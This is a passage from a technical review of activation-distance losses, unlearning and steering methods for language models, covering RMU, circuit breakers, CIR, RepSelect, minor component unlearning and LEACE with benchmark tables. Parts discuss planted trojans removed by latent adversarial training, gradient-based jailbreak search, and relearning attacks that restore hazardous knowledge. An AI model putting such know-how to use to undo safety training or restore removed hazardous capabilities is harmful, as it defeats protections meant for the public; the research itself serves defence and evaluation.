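The paper gives two reasons why activation matching failed. First, most of the matched tokens, about 600 per conversation, have no counterpart in the clean prompt, which contains only the original question. Second, the losses weight every coordinate equally, which dilutes their effect on the few directions that carry distress. The paper cites other work that found such directions and showed that they influence behaviour.

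The dilution argument is close to the general worry about activation distances, but its wording is slightly inaccurate, because squared error has its largest gradient where the gap is largest. The experiment provides little support for the argument. Three very different distances failed to a similar degree, which suggests a shared cause, such as the missing counterparts, which would affect all three. A direct test would use the same tokens but apply the loss only to the distress directions. Some of the increase in distress seems to come from fine-tuning in general, since ordinary instruction training raised it too.

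The more reliable lesson is that squared error on attention outputs can be unstable when applied across all layers. Gautam and colleagues found that it was the least stable of seven attention losses and grew exponentially in the later layers. Self-other overlap uses the same kind of distance, but at a single layer, so one layer can't dominate the others.

### A separate limit for each neuron

Latent adversarial training limits how far a perturbation can move the activations, and Casper and colleagues compared an unnormalised distance limit with a normalised one. The normalised version multiplies each neuron's perturbation by that neuron's standard deviation in the current batch, with a minimum so that neurons that barely vary are still perturbed. A neuron with a standard deviation of 20 can then move 40 times as far as one with 0.5. Casper and colleagues call this whitening, but it corresponds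 to standardising because it ignores correlations between neurons.

They compared the two limits on three tasks: classifying images with a ResNet-50, detecting descriptions of injuries with DeBERTa-v3-large, and generating text with Llama-2-7B-chat. In each, they first planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a specific wrong output. They then continued training on clean data and measured performance on ordinary inputs, unfamiliar attacks and the trojans.

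Latent adversarial training usually gave a better trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness than perturbing the inputs did. The normalised limit made no clear difference on any task, and Casper and colleagues pooled the results for both limits in their main analysis. They compared the limits using scatter plots of many training runs, so they could have missed a modest effect.

The effect is probably weak here. An inner search finds the disturbance that raises the loss most, so it can concentrate on sensitive directions under either limit. Casper and colleagues also tried several limit sizes for each method, which compensates for any difference in overall scale.

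The normalised limit may also have introduced a new distortion. The Llama-2-7B experiment disturbed layer 4, and massive activations appear in that model after layer 2. In the earlier example, a single value of 1,000 in 512 tokens gave a dimension a standard deviation of about 44. The normalised limit would let that dimension move almost 90 times as far as one with a standard deviation of 0.5, even at tokens where its value is normally small. Leaving massive activations out of the standard deviations would make the test fairer.

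This null result doesn't contradict the large differences between distances on MLP states. Gautam and colleagues changed the distance that training reduces but kept the learning rate fixed, so differences in scale could affect their results. Casper and colleagues changed only the limit on a disturbance and tuned its size. Only they rescaled individual neurons, and they found no benefit. Together, the two comparisons support tuning the overall scale of a loss more strongly than standardising its dimensions. But a limit on a disturbance is a poor stand-in for a loss that pulls activations together, so standardising could still help with such a loss.

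Latent adversarial training can concentrate activation differences in fewer directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7B with a plain Euclidean limit on the size of the perturbations, and compared activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The top two components held about 74% of the variance in the differences, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% in a version trained with perturbed inputs. A squared distance between harmful and harmless prompts would therefore depend even more on two directions in the trained model. Abbas and colleagues did not train a version with a normalised limit, so the Euclidean limit may not be the cause.

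## Training experiments that push activations apart

A loss that pushes two activations apart needs a target distance, whereas one that pulls them together can aim for zero. The right target depends on how long the activations already are, and early work on these methods mostly tuned lengths. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 instead changed which directions the training uses, and they give the most direct evidence so far on whether dominant components weaken a safety method.

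### How long RMU's target has to be

RMU pulls all forget-set activations toward a fixed point $c\,u$, whose length is $c$. Dang and colleagues set $c$ to 6.5 and ran RMU on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, once for each layer from 3 to 31. It worked in layers 3 to 10 but not in the middle and later layers. In the early layers, forget-set activations were shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were longer than 6.5 from the start, and their length did not change.

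The mean offset may explain this failure, though nobody has tested this. The formula alone doesn't explain it, because the gradient $2(h-cu)$ is large when $h$ is long. When $h$ is much longer than $cu$, most of the gradient lies along $h$, so following it shrinks the offset. Benign text has the same offset, so the retain term, which had a weight of 1,200, resists the change. When $cu$ is longer, most of the gradient lies along $u$, and the model can learn to add $u$ to the activations for hazardous text only.

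Adaptive RMU sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length, and the reported results used a multiple of five. At layer 7, where RMU already worked, the change made a small difference. Random guessing gives 25% on all three tests.

| Zephyr-7B, layer 7 | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
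| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

The gains were larger across all layers. Adaptive RMU cut average accuracy by a further 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity in layers 11 to 31, and by a further 13.1% and 3.6% in layers 3 to 10. RMU's fixed target was already long enough in those early layers, so the adaptive version must do more than fix the failure in the later ones.

Length does not explain everything, though. Dang and colleagues also ran adaptive RMU on three other models, and neighbouring layers gave very different results.

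| Model | Layer | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | original | 64.8% | 60.0% |
| Yi-6B | 7 | 26.1% | 56.5% |
| Yi-6B | 8 | 63.3% | 59.9% |
| Yi-6B | 9 | 26.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 71.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral-7B | original | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 31.4% | 54.5% |

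The target scales with activation length at every layer, so length can't explain why layer 8 of Yi-6B fails when the layers on either side work. Even a sudden jump in length at layer 8 would normally persist into layer 9. Some of the variation may be chance, since each figure seems to come from a single run.

### Cosine in place of distance

The length of the target has no effect on a cosine loss. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) replaced both of RMU's squared distances with cosines in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. They also let the training procedure adjust the weight of the retain term. Their score multiplies success at unlearning by retained performance on MMLU, after correcting for guessing.

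| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine and learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cosine version ranked first on three models but scored zero on the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. By definition, a zero means that MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing (the only other way to get one is to answer every WMDP question correctly). The damage could have come from the cosine retain term, which lets benign activations change length freely, or from the learned retain weight, which can end up too low. Atil and colleagues describe the procedure as adjusting the weight to lower the total loss, and since the retain loss is never negative, a smaller weight always does that.

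They changed the distance and the weighting together, so we can't tell from the table whether cosine caused the gains. The table does show that each model still needs its own tuning when length is removed from the loss. In their related experiments on toxic language, the final retain weights ranged from 0.41 for Olmo3-7B to 78 for Mistral-7B.

### A larger gap or only a longer activation

Circuit breakers, representation bending and triplet losses have no fixed target, so one might judge them by how far the activations moved. Suppose the original activation has length $r_0$, the new one has length $r$, and the angle between them is $\varphi$. Then

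$$\|h-h_0\|^2 = r^2 + r_0^2 - 2\,r\,r_0\cos\varphi$$

Reversing the direction of an activation of length $r_0$ moves it a distance of $2r_0$, and so does tripling its length without changing its direction. After tripling, RMSNorm removes the extra length, so the next layer receives exactly the same input as before. The extra length does reduce the relative effect of whatever later layers add to the residual stream, but the activation's content and direction are unchanged.

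Representation bending rewards the Euclidean distance between the original and new activations on unsafe text without limit. Tripling an activation's length is therefore rewarded as much as reversing its direction, and no other term in the loss directly limits the length of unsafe activations. The triplet losses of Simko and colleagues have the same weakness if the user picks Euclidean distance. If all harmful activations move to one point ten times as far from the origin as the benign ones, they are close to their own mean and far from both their old positions and every benign activation, whatever the angles. With cosine distance, they would have to change direction. A Euclidean gap between harmful and benign activations is therefore weak evidence of separation unless the lengths and angles are also reported.

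RMU lengthens activations by design in the early layers, and Dang and colleagues found that a larger $c$ also turns them closer to $u$, so the gap under RMU reflects changes in both length and direction. Activations also tend to grow under cosine losses like that of circuit breakers. When Sondej and Yang switched to a dot product, the same amount of unlearning disrupted the model much less, so some of the movement under the cosine loss was evidently damage that wasn't necessary for unlearning.

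RMU models resist jailbreaks that search for a harmful prompt by following gradients, but this doesn't show that the knowledge has been removed from the weights. Dang and colleagues explain that once every forget-set activation lies near the same point, changing the prompt hardly moves the activation, so the gradient is almost useless for the search.

A relearning test checks for this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on part of the removed material, or on related text, and measuring how much comes back on questions left out of the fine-tuning. Sondej and Yang ran such a test on circuit breakers with Llama-3.1-8B and hazardous biology questions. After relearning, their own method's reduction in accuracy was over 30 times larger than that of circuit breakers, and it raised the model's loss on Wikipedia text about a thirtieth as much. On cybersecurity questions, the retain term undid the circuit-breaker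 run's earlier gains before any relearning. Zou and colleagues built circuit breakers to interrupt harmful output under unusual prompts, so this test goes beyond their purpose.

### Pushing along chosen directions

A loss can also measure activations along a relevant direction instead of using the full distance. Atil and colleagues found that an RMU-style loss lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to recognise toxic text, took its weight vector $w$, and penalised $(h\cdot w)^2$ on toxic prompts. This lowered toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

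Outlier dimensions affect this loss only to the extent that $w$ gives them weight. In layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, the weights of $w$ are spread over many dimensions, with no small group of extreme ones. The mean offset can still interfere. The classifier's decision boundary is $h\cdot w+b=0$, where $b$ is a learned constant, but the loss pushes $h\cdot w$ to zero. Unless $b$ is zero, the loss pushes activations towards a point that the classifier may still label as toxic, or as very clean. Centring the activations first would reduce the problem.

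*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two directions, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and one that tracks refusal. On harmful prompts, its loss raises the cosine between the activation and each direction until the cosine reaches a margin. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell 4.67-fold on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75-fold on Qwen2.5-7B. Both directions are differences in means, so a large offset in the activation makes the same margin harder to reach. The training also used written refusals as targets, so it is hard to say how much the activation loss contributed.

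These methods need a direction to start from, and a developer who wants to remove thousands of facts about pathogens does not have one. The papers on dominant components instead identify the directions that unlearning should leave unchanged.

### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

Hazardous and harmless texts about the same field have a lot in common, and unlearning tends to damage what they share. When Dang and colleagues used biology papers and code instead of Wikipedia articles as the retain set, adaptive RMU had almost no effect at most layers. At layers 6 and 10 it removed the hazardous knowledge, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to about 30%. They attribute this to overlapping vocabulary, since on average about a fifth of the words in a biology retain text also occur in a given forget text.

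Sondej and Yang found the problem in weight updates for single facts. They computed the update that would make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and the one that would make it forget that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 84%, so most of what the first one changes is unrelated to France.

Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), cleans each update before applying it. It works on the MLP layers:

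1. Run the forget texts through the model. For every MLP weight matrix, record the activation $a$ that enters it and the loss gradient $g$ at its output.
2. Compute the mean of the recorded activations and their top 24 principal components. Do the same for the gradients, with 36 components.
3. Remove from each activation its part along the mean, and then its parts along the components. Clean the gradients in the same way.
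4. Build the weight update from the cleaned vectors.
5. Recompute the means and components after each pass through the forget texts, because they drift.

For activations, with $\hat\mu$ as the mean scaled to length one and $p_k$ as the components, step 3 is

$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu, \qquad \tilde a = a' - \sum_{k=1}^{24}(a'\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

An offset that all inputs share spreads a weight update to unrelated texts, as the earlier algebra showed. Principal component analysis would miss this offset because it first subtracts the mean. Treating the mean as an extra component, numbered zero, removes it from the update. Removing anywhere from 12 to 48 components gives similar results, but leaving in the first few activation components makes the results much worse.

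Sondej and Yang's loss is the dot product between an MLP's new and original outputs, with a minimum of zero. Unlike a cosine, it doesn't fall when training merely adds a large random vector. They divide it by the average squared length of the original outputs so that later layers, whose outputs are longer, don't dominate. Using MLP outputs instead of the residual stream improved the trade-off between unlearning and damage by 40%. They leave out the first token because changing it would disrupt every text. In Llama models, this also keeps that token's massive activations out of the loss.

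They also found that, in 50 unlearning runs, relearning restored accuracy at most to the level it had when the loss on benign text first rose by 0.1%, so anything unlearned before that point stayed unlearned. Later unlearning was usually reversible. When they stopped the older methods at the same 0.1%, the best had lowered accuracy by one percentage point. They chose the 0.1% threshold by trial and error on one setup, so it may differ for other models.

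### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, simplified the method and measured where different updates land. RepSelect makes a single pass over the forget set and adds up the weight gradients of an ordinary output loss. It then shrinks the update along the top 512 singular directions $v_i$ of that sum. If $\lambda_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ the weakest of the 512, the activation side becomes

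$$a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

If a direction is 20 times as strong as the weakest, the method keeps 5% of the component along it. It scales the gradients in the same way. A temporary adapter first brings out the unwanted behaviour so that the update can act on it, and the developer discards the adapter afterwards.

Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five forget sets, which covered hazardous knowledge, facts about real people, sycophancy and advice on abusing animals. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by the same small amount. The table gives the probability of the correct answer to hazardous biology questions in Llama-3.1-8B. NPO is a method that trains on outputs.

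| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| NPO | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| RepSelect | 2.0% | 3.8% |

After relearning, a drop of 13 points remains for RepSelect and 2 for NPO. Across all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect's drop was 4 to 40 times as large as the best competitor's, with a median of 10. These ratios look large because most competitors barely unlearned anything under the strict limit on damage. But even with a limit 30 times looser, the competitors' answer probabilities stayed above 11%, while RepSelect's reached 0.5%, though its MMLU score fell sharply.

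The result also held after compression. Rounding the weights to four bits left RepSelect's answer probability at 1.9%. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) found across 417 combinations of methods that compression often interferes with other changes to a model.

#### Where the updates land

To explain the result, Sondej and colleagues computed principal components of forget-set activations at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the top 50 components account for 36.4% of the variance on retain-set text, but their more detailed figures are inconsistent with that percentage.

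| Components | Share of forget-set variance | Share of retain-set variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% |

The top 100 components hold only 14% of the retain-set variance, so the top 50 must hold less. The 36.4% may be a share of the variance within the 400 analysed components.

The table also complicates their explanation that the top components are common to both kinds of text while the lower ones are specific to the forget set. The top ten components' share of total variance is over four times as large in forget-set text as in retain-set text, while for components 300 to 400 the ratio is only 1.4. By this measure, the top components are more specific to the forget set. They are still risky to edit, because each of the top ten holds about 0.45% of retain-set variance, compared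 with about 0.04% for each of the last hundred. Judging by the texts that activate them, the top components in a smaller Llama model represent broad themes such as anthrax attacks, while a low one represents details such as a genetic technique for one strain of rotavirus. Such a theme can be typical of hazardous text and still matter to ordinary biology.

The top 50 components also receive a large share of the weight updates. The competing methods place 33–41% of their update there, fine-tuning in the relearning test places 34%, and RepSelect places about 6%. An even spread would give 12.5% if this analysis also used 400 components. These percentages count only the part of each update that falls within the analysed components, and most of the update could lie outside them. All four competing methods in this comparison appear to train on outputs. Sondej and colleagues left RMU, the one competitor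 based on an activation distance, out of a similar comparison on other models because it changes a single layer.

A more convincing test confined the unlearning update to one band of components at a time. Updates to lower-variance bands generally removed more knowledge, and relearning restored less of it. But for animal abuse in Qwen3.5-9B, updates to higher-variance bands removed more at first, and relearning reversed more of that removal.

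RepSelect's loss is not an activation distance, so its success is not evidence that changing a distance would help. The method is closer to whitening the update. The version that Sondej and colleagues now recommend takes its directions from the retain set and divides by $\lambda_i^2$, which approximates multiplying the update by an inverse covariance matrix on each side. The choice of reference set matters, as it did for whitened distances. When dividing by $\lambda_i^2$, switching from the forget set to the retain set lowered the answer probability after relearning from 37.5% to 23.8% for facts about people in Qwen3.5-9B.

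### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues did change the distance itself. They first tracked MLP outputs in Llama-3.1-8B through unlearning and relearning. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the same token's activation in the original, unlearned and relearned model. For each principal component $v_k$ of the forget set, they measured how much of the change relearning reversed:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u-h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

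A value of 1 means a full return to the original, and 0 means no return. Unlearning mostly moved activations along the dominant components, where relearning often reversed over 90% of the change. Minor components moved less and recovered less. The pattern was similar across several losses, including RMU, and several ways of training the weights.

Two theorems offer an explanation. According to the first, unlearning moves activations along each component in proportion to that component's variance $\sigma_k^2$, apart from a small noise term:

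$$\mathbb{E}\big[((h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k)^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2 + O(\tau^2)$$

According to the second, relearning reverses the change faster along high-variance components. After $T_r$ steps, and with some constant $c'$,

$$\mathrm{Recovery}_k \approx 1-\exp(-c'\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

When a dominant component has recovered 95% of the way, a component with a hundredth of its variance has recovered about 3%. The smaller component needs a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%.

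The measured recovery ratios are better evidence than the two theorems, whose proofs depend on strong simplifications beyond the infinitely wide network mentioned earlier. The first proof treats RMU's target as a noise term much smaller than the top component's variance. But the target has a squared length of $c^2$, and RMU works best when $c$ exceeds the length of the activations. In that case $c^2$ is larger than all of their variance combined, so the theorem doesn't cover the setting where RMU is useful. The second proof shows that relearning gradients are large along dominant components, but its conclusion that they pull activations back to their old values doesn't follow, because large gradients could also point elsewhere.

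Xiao and colleagues also argue that, when averaged over a batch, gradients reinforce each other along components where texts on one topic agree and cancel along components where each text has its own value. When a share $\rho$ of a component's variance is common to a topic, a batch of $B$ texts has a signal-to-noise ratio of about $\sqrt{B\rho/(1-\rho)}$. For 32 texts, the ratio is 17 at $\rho=0.9$ and 0.6 at $\rho=0.01$. The argument assumes that $\rho$ is high for dominant components and near zero for minor ones, but no measurement of $\rho$ supports this assumption yet.

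Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the mean direction and the top components from an activation before the loss sees it. With $v_0$ as the mean direction,

$$P(h) = h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(h\cdot v_k)\,v_k, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|P(h)-c\,u\|^2$$

The loss on the right is the RMU version. Another version applies $P$ to both activations in MLP breaking, the dot-product loss of Sondej and Yang. As written, $P$ removes these directions exactly only if the mean is perpendicular to the components. If the mean lay along the first component, the formula would subtract the part of the activation in that direction twice, reversing its sign.

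### Why changing the distance alone did so little

The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions. The original model scores 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. "Filtered" means CIR cleaned the weight updates, and "projected" means MCU changed the loss. The last column is the loss on Wikipedia text relative to the original model.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU | Loss on Wikipedia text |
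|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 1.207 |
| RMU, projected | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% | 1.202 |
| RMU, filtered | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% | 1.006 |
| RMU, both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% | 1.006 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% | 1.132 |
| MLP breaking, projected | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% | 1.105 |
| MLP breaking, filtered | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% | 1.001 |
| MLP breaking, both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% | 1.001 |

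Projecting the loss lowered RMU's accuracy after relearning by 0.7 points when used alone and by 7.2 points when added to filtering. The algebra of weight updates suggests that this is because the projection removes dominant components from the gradient at the layer where the loss measures activations, but doesn't change the activations entering each weight matrix. The shared mean and dominant components of those activations spread the update to every related text, and relearning on related text can restore the knowledge through the same components. CIR removes them from those activations as well. Dominant components can also return to the gradient as it passes backwards through earlier layers, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the weight update may not stay within the minor components.

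Another weakness of RMU is that it uses the same target for all forget texts, which adds a common shift $c\,u$ to their activations. The projection removes old shared directions from the loss, but this shift is a new shared direction, and relearning on any text of that kind could undo it. MLP breaking has no common target, and its results after relearning are much better once CIR filters the updates. Other differences between the two losses could also contribute.

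The unfiltered runs also continued until loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 10–21%, compared with less than 1% for the filtered runs. If unlearning becomes reversible once the damage passes about 0.1%, as Sondej and Yang found, no change to the unlearning loss could have shown much benefit in the unfiltered runs. A fair test of the projection alone would stop training as early as in the filtered runs, though the model might then have unlearned very little.

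The 0.7-point difference could also be due to chance. The relearning test holds out a fifth of 203 questions, about 41, so 0.7 points is less than a third of one question, although the score averages probabilities and so varies less than a count of right answers would. However, adding the projection lowered accuracy after relearning for both losses on all three datasets, with and without filtering. On a set of questions about the dates of historical events, adding it to plain RMU lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

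The gain also depends on which directions the projection removes. When the projection was added to filtered MLP breaking, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with 32 top directions removed, 36.9% with 32 middle ones and 37.6% with 32 random ones, about the same as removing none. When Xiao and colleagues compared runs with nearly equal accuracy after unlearning, the projection still lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6%.

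Evidence for including the mean in the projection is mixed. For cybersecurity, including it changed accuracy after relearning from 31.7% to 31.6%. For biology, leaving it out raised accuracy from 26.4% to 35.4%, which is worse than using no projection, but the biology figures come from only about 29 held-out questions. The printed formula for $P$ could also make results erratic if the mean overlaps with the components.

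Sharpness-aware minimisation, which ignores components and trains a model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the unlearning, sometimes did better than the projection. When combined with filtered MLP breaking, it scored 28.5% on cybersecurity questions after relearning, compared with 31.6% for the projection (lower is better). It did worse than the projection on biology and historical dates. Avoiding dominant components can therefore make unlearning last, but its advantage over other methods varies.

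### Dominant components and outlier dimensions

None of these papers tests outlier dimensions separately. They remove principal components but don't report how much of each component comes from its largest coordinate. If a component is spread over many coordinates, neither standardising nor deleting a few outlier dimensions would remove it.

At least some of the top components seem to represent topics. Sondej and colleagues translated components into the tokens most associated with each one. In a middle layer of a Llama model, the top component's tokens include "virus", "viral", "RNA" and "protein". In the first layer, one component separates common words such as "the" and "in" from words about viruses. This resembles the link between outlier dimensions and word frequency in BERT, but a component can reflect word frequency without lying along a single coordinate.

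The location also differs, since most of the component measurements come from the inputs or outputs of MLPs, while the largest outliers are usually in the residual stream. Massive activations originate in one or two early layers, so the MLP outputs of later layers don't contain them. Xiao and colleagues computed components over all tokens of the forget set, so the top component could consist mostly of a single massive activation, but only in the layer that writes it. RMU with the projected loss is the exception because it measures the residual stream, and it is also the version that gained least on cybersecurity questions.

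One more set of runs with the same loss, filter and stopping point could separate the two explanations. The first run would project out the top components, the second would standardise each dimension, and the third would delete outlier dimensions, matching the number of components removed in the first. If standardising or deletion worked as well as projection, the problem would lie in a few stored coordinates. The spread of topics over many coordinates suggests that only projection would work, in which case the usual corrections for outlier dimensions would not make unlearning last.

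## Steering experiments

Additive steering adds a vector to a running model's activations, so there is no training loss for an outlier dimension to dominate. Uneven geometry can still interfere with it. The estimated vector may contain leftover offset or noise, adding a vector of a given size may affect some activations more than others, and two vectors may look more alike than they are.

### When the offset cancels

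Most steering vectors are difference-in-means vectors. If $f$ is what the target behaviour adds to the activations, and $b_+$ and $b_-$ are the offsets of the two sets of prompts, then

$$v = f + (b_+ - b_-)$$

The offset disappears only if both sets of prompts share it, and a difference in prompt length can prevent that. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in some dimension, all other tokens have 0, and a researcher averages over every token in each prompt. Prompts of 10 tokens then average 100 in that dimension and prompts of 20 tokens average 50, so the steering vector gets a value of 50 there even though the first token is the same in both sets. Using only the last token, or skipping the first, avoids this.

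A steering vector averaged from a single set of prompts still contains the mean activation shared across texts, because there is no second set to subtract. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) builds vectors from examples of one kind of text with no obvious opposite, such as fantasy stories, and corrects them by subtracting the mean activation on a sample of general training text.

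Without centring, the GPT-2 XL vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all pointed most strongly toward the same five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the top five tokens included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

The invented activations with a constant 30 in one dimension show why. Suppose two genres each add a vector of length 3 in the other dimensions, at right angles to each other. The two genres' vectors have a cosine of 0.99 before centring and 0 after it. Adding an uncentred vector also raises the constant from 30 to 60, so everything else in the activation is about 45% smaller after the next normalisation.

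Centring also improved behaviour. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to GPT-J-6B's activations so that it would do the task without demonstrations. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring did not help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict where it would. This may be because anisotropy describes the offset but not the length of $f$.

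Neither kind of subtraction removes sampling noise, which is largest in high-variance dimensions. For example, suppose a behaviour shifts one ordinary dimension by 1 in the invented activations that have one dimension of standard deviation 20. With 25 prompts in each set, this signal makes up about 2% of the vector's expected squared length. The rest is noise, over half of it in the high-variance dimension. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the signal's share rises to over 40%.

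### A direction for classifying and a direction for adding

Whitening suggests a different vector. Suppose the activations with and without a concept follow bell curves with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at $h$ is

$$\log\frac{p_+(h)}{p_-(h)} = (\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \text{constant}$$

The terms that are quadratic in $h$ cancel because both classes have the same $\Sigma$. If the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier picks the one with the higher density, so it needs only the projection of $h$ on

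$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad \delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

This is linear discriminant analysis. $w$ and $\delta$ point the same way when activations have the same variance in every direction, but in a transformer their directions can differ a lot.

In the earlier example, the two dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the concept shifts them by $\delta = (2, 1)$, then $w$ is proportional to $(-7, 82)$. A classifier that projects on $w$ is right 83% of the time, compared with 55% for one that projects on $\delta$. The first dimension gets a negative weight because it is useful mainly for predicting the noise in the second.

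Adding $w$ to an activation would be a mistake, though. The concept raises the first dimension but adding $w$ lowers it, so if a later layer reads the concept from that dimension, adding $w$ changes the reading in the wrong direction. More generally, suppose a later layer reads activations with weights $q$ and gives higher readings, on average, when the concept is present. Then $q\cdot\delta$ is positive, so adding $\delta$ always raises the reading, but adding $w$ may not. Adding $w$ also departs more from the usual pattern of variation. At equal length, it is a step 2.7 times as large as adding $\delta$, measured by Mahalanobis distance.

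Marks and Tegmark (2023) also used the plain mean difference for interventions in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements. They applied the inverse covariance only to classify statements like those they had fitted it on. As classifiers, mean differences transferred to other kinds of statements about as well as logistic regression did, but adding them to the activations had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true than adding the logistic regression directions. A direction's accuracy as a classifier is therefore poor evidence that it will steer well.

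In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) found that the plain mean difference steered better overall than the whitened direction in two models. They suggested that estimating the covariance takes far more samples.

### Erasing a concept

Whitening is useful for removing a concept, because the size of the change then has to depend on the activation. LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers trained with the usual losses can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean.

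For a concept with two classes, the formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations together. The fraction uses the whitened direction to estimate how much of the concept the activation contains. The change itself is along the plain mean difference.

A simpler method removes each activation's component along $\delta$, which also makes the class means equal. In the two-dimensional example with equally common classes, this moves activations by an average squared distance of 89, compared with 2.6 for LEACE. The squared distance is 34 times as large as necessary because the projection on $\delta$ mostly reflects the noisy first dimension.

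LEACE also largely avoids having to choose a distance, because the same map gives the smallest change under a broad class of norms, including ones that weight some directions more than others. However, its guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a later layer of the model can still detect the concept nonlinearly.

### Removing what other concepts share

A mean difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. If most of the angry examples happen to be about traffic, the "anger" vector will also push the model toward traffic. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove such by-products by comparing the target concept with several others:

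1. Compute the mean activation for each concept, and average those means to get the grand mean $\mu_G$.
2. For each concept $c$, compute the scatter $S_c$, a matrix that records how far its activations lie from $\mu_G$ in every direction.
3. For the target concept $t$, subtract the average scatter of the others, with a weight $r$:

$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal N_t|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal N_t} S_c$$

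4. Keep the $k$ directions in which $A_t$ is largest, and project $\mu_t-\mu_G$ onto them.

Here $\mathcal N_t$ is the set of other concepts. A direction in which all concepts vary strongly gets a low score when $r$ is large enough, so the method tends to drop the shared dominant components. Unlike whitening, it never divides by a small variance, so it can't amplify noise in low-variance directions.

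The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench, a collection of open-ended concepts, has scores from 0 to 2, and the other three tests have scores from 0 to 100.

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Plain mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
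| Contrastive subspace, fixed $k$ and $r$ | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive subspace, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The tuned version beat all six competing steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four tests. It had more settings to tune than the plain mean difference, which gave it an advantage. But with $k=32$ and $r=1$ in all 12 combinations, it still beat every competitor in 10. A simple instruction in the prompt did better on AxBench in all three models.

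In a 20-turn conversation with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 93% to 80% with the new method, and from 36% to 10% with the plain mean difference.

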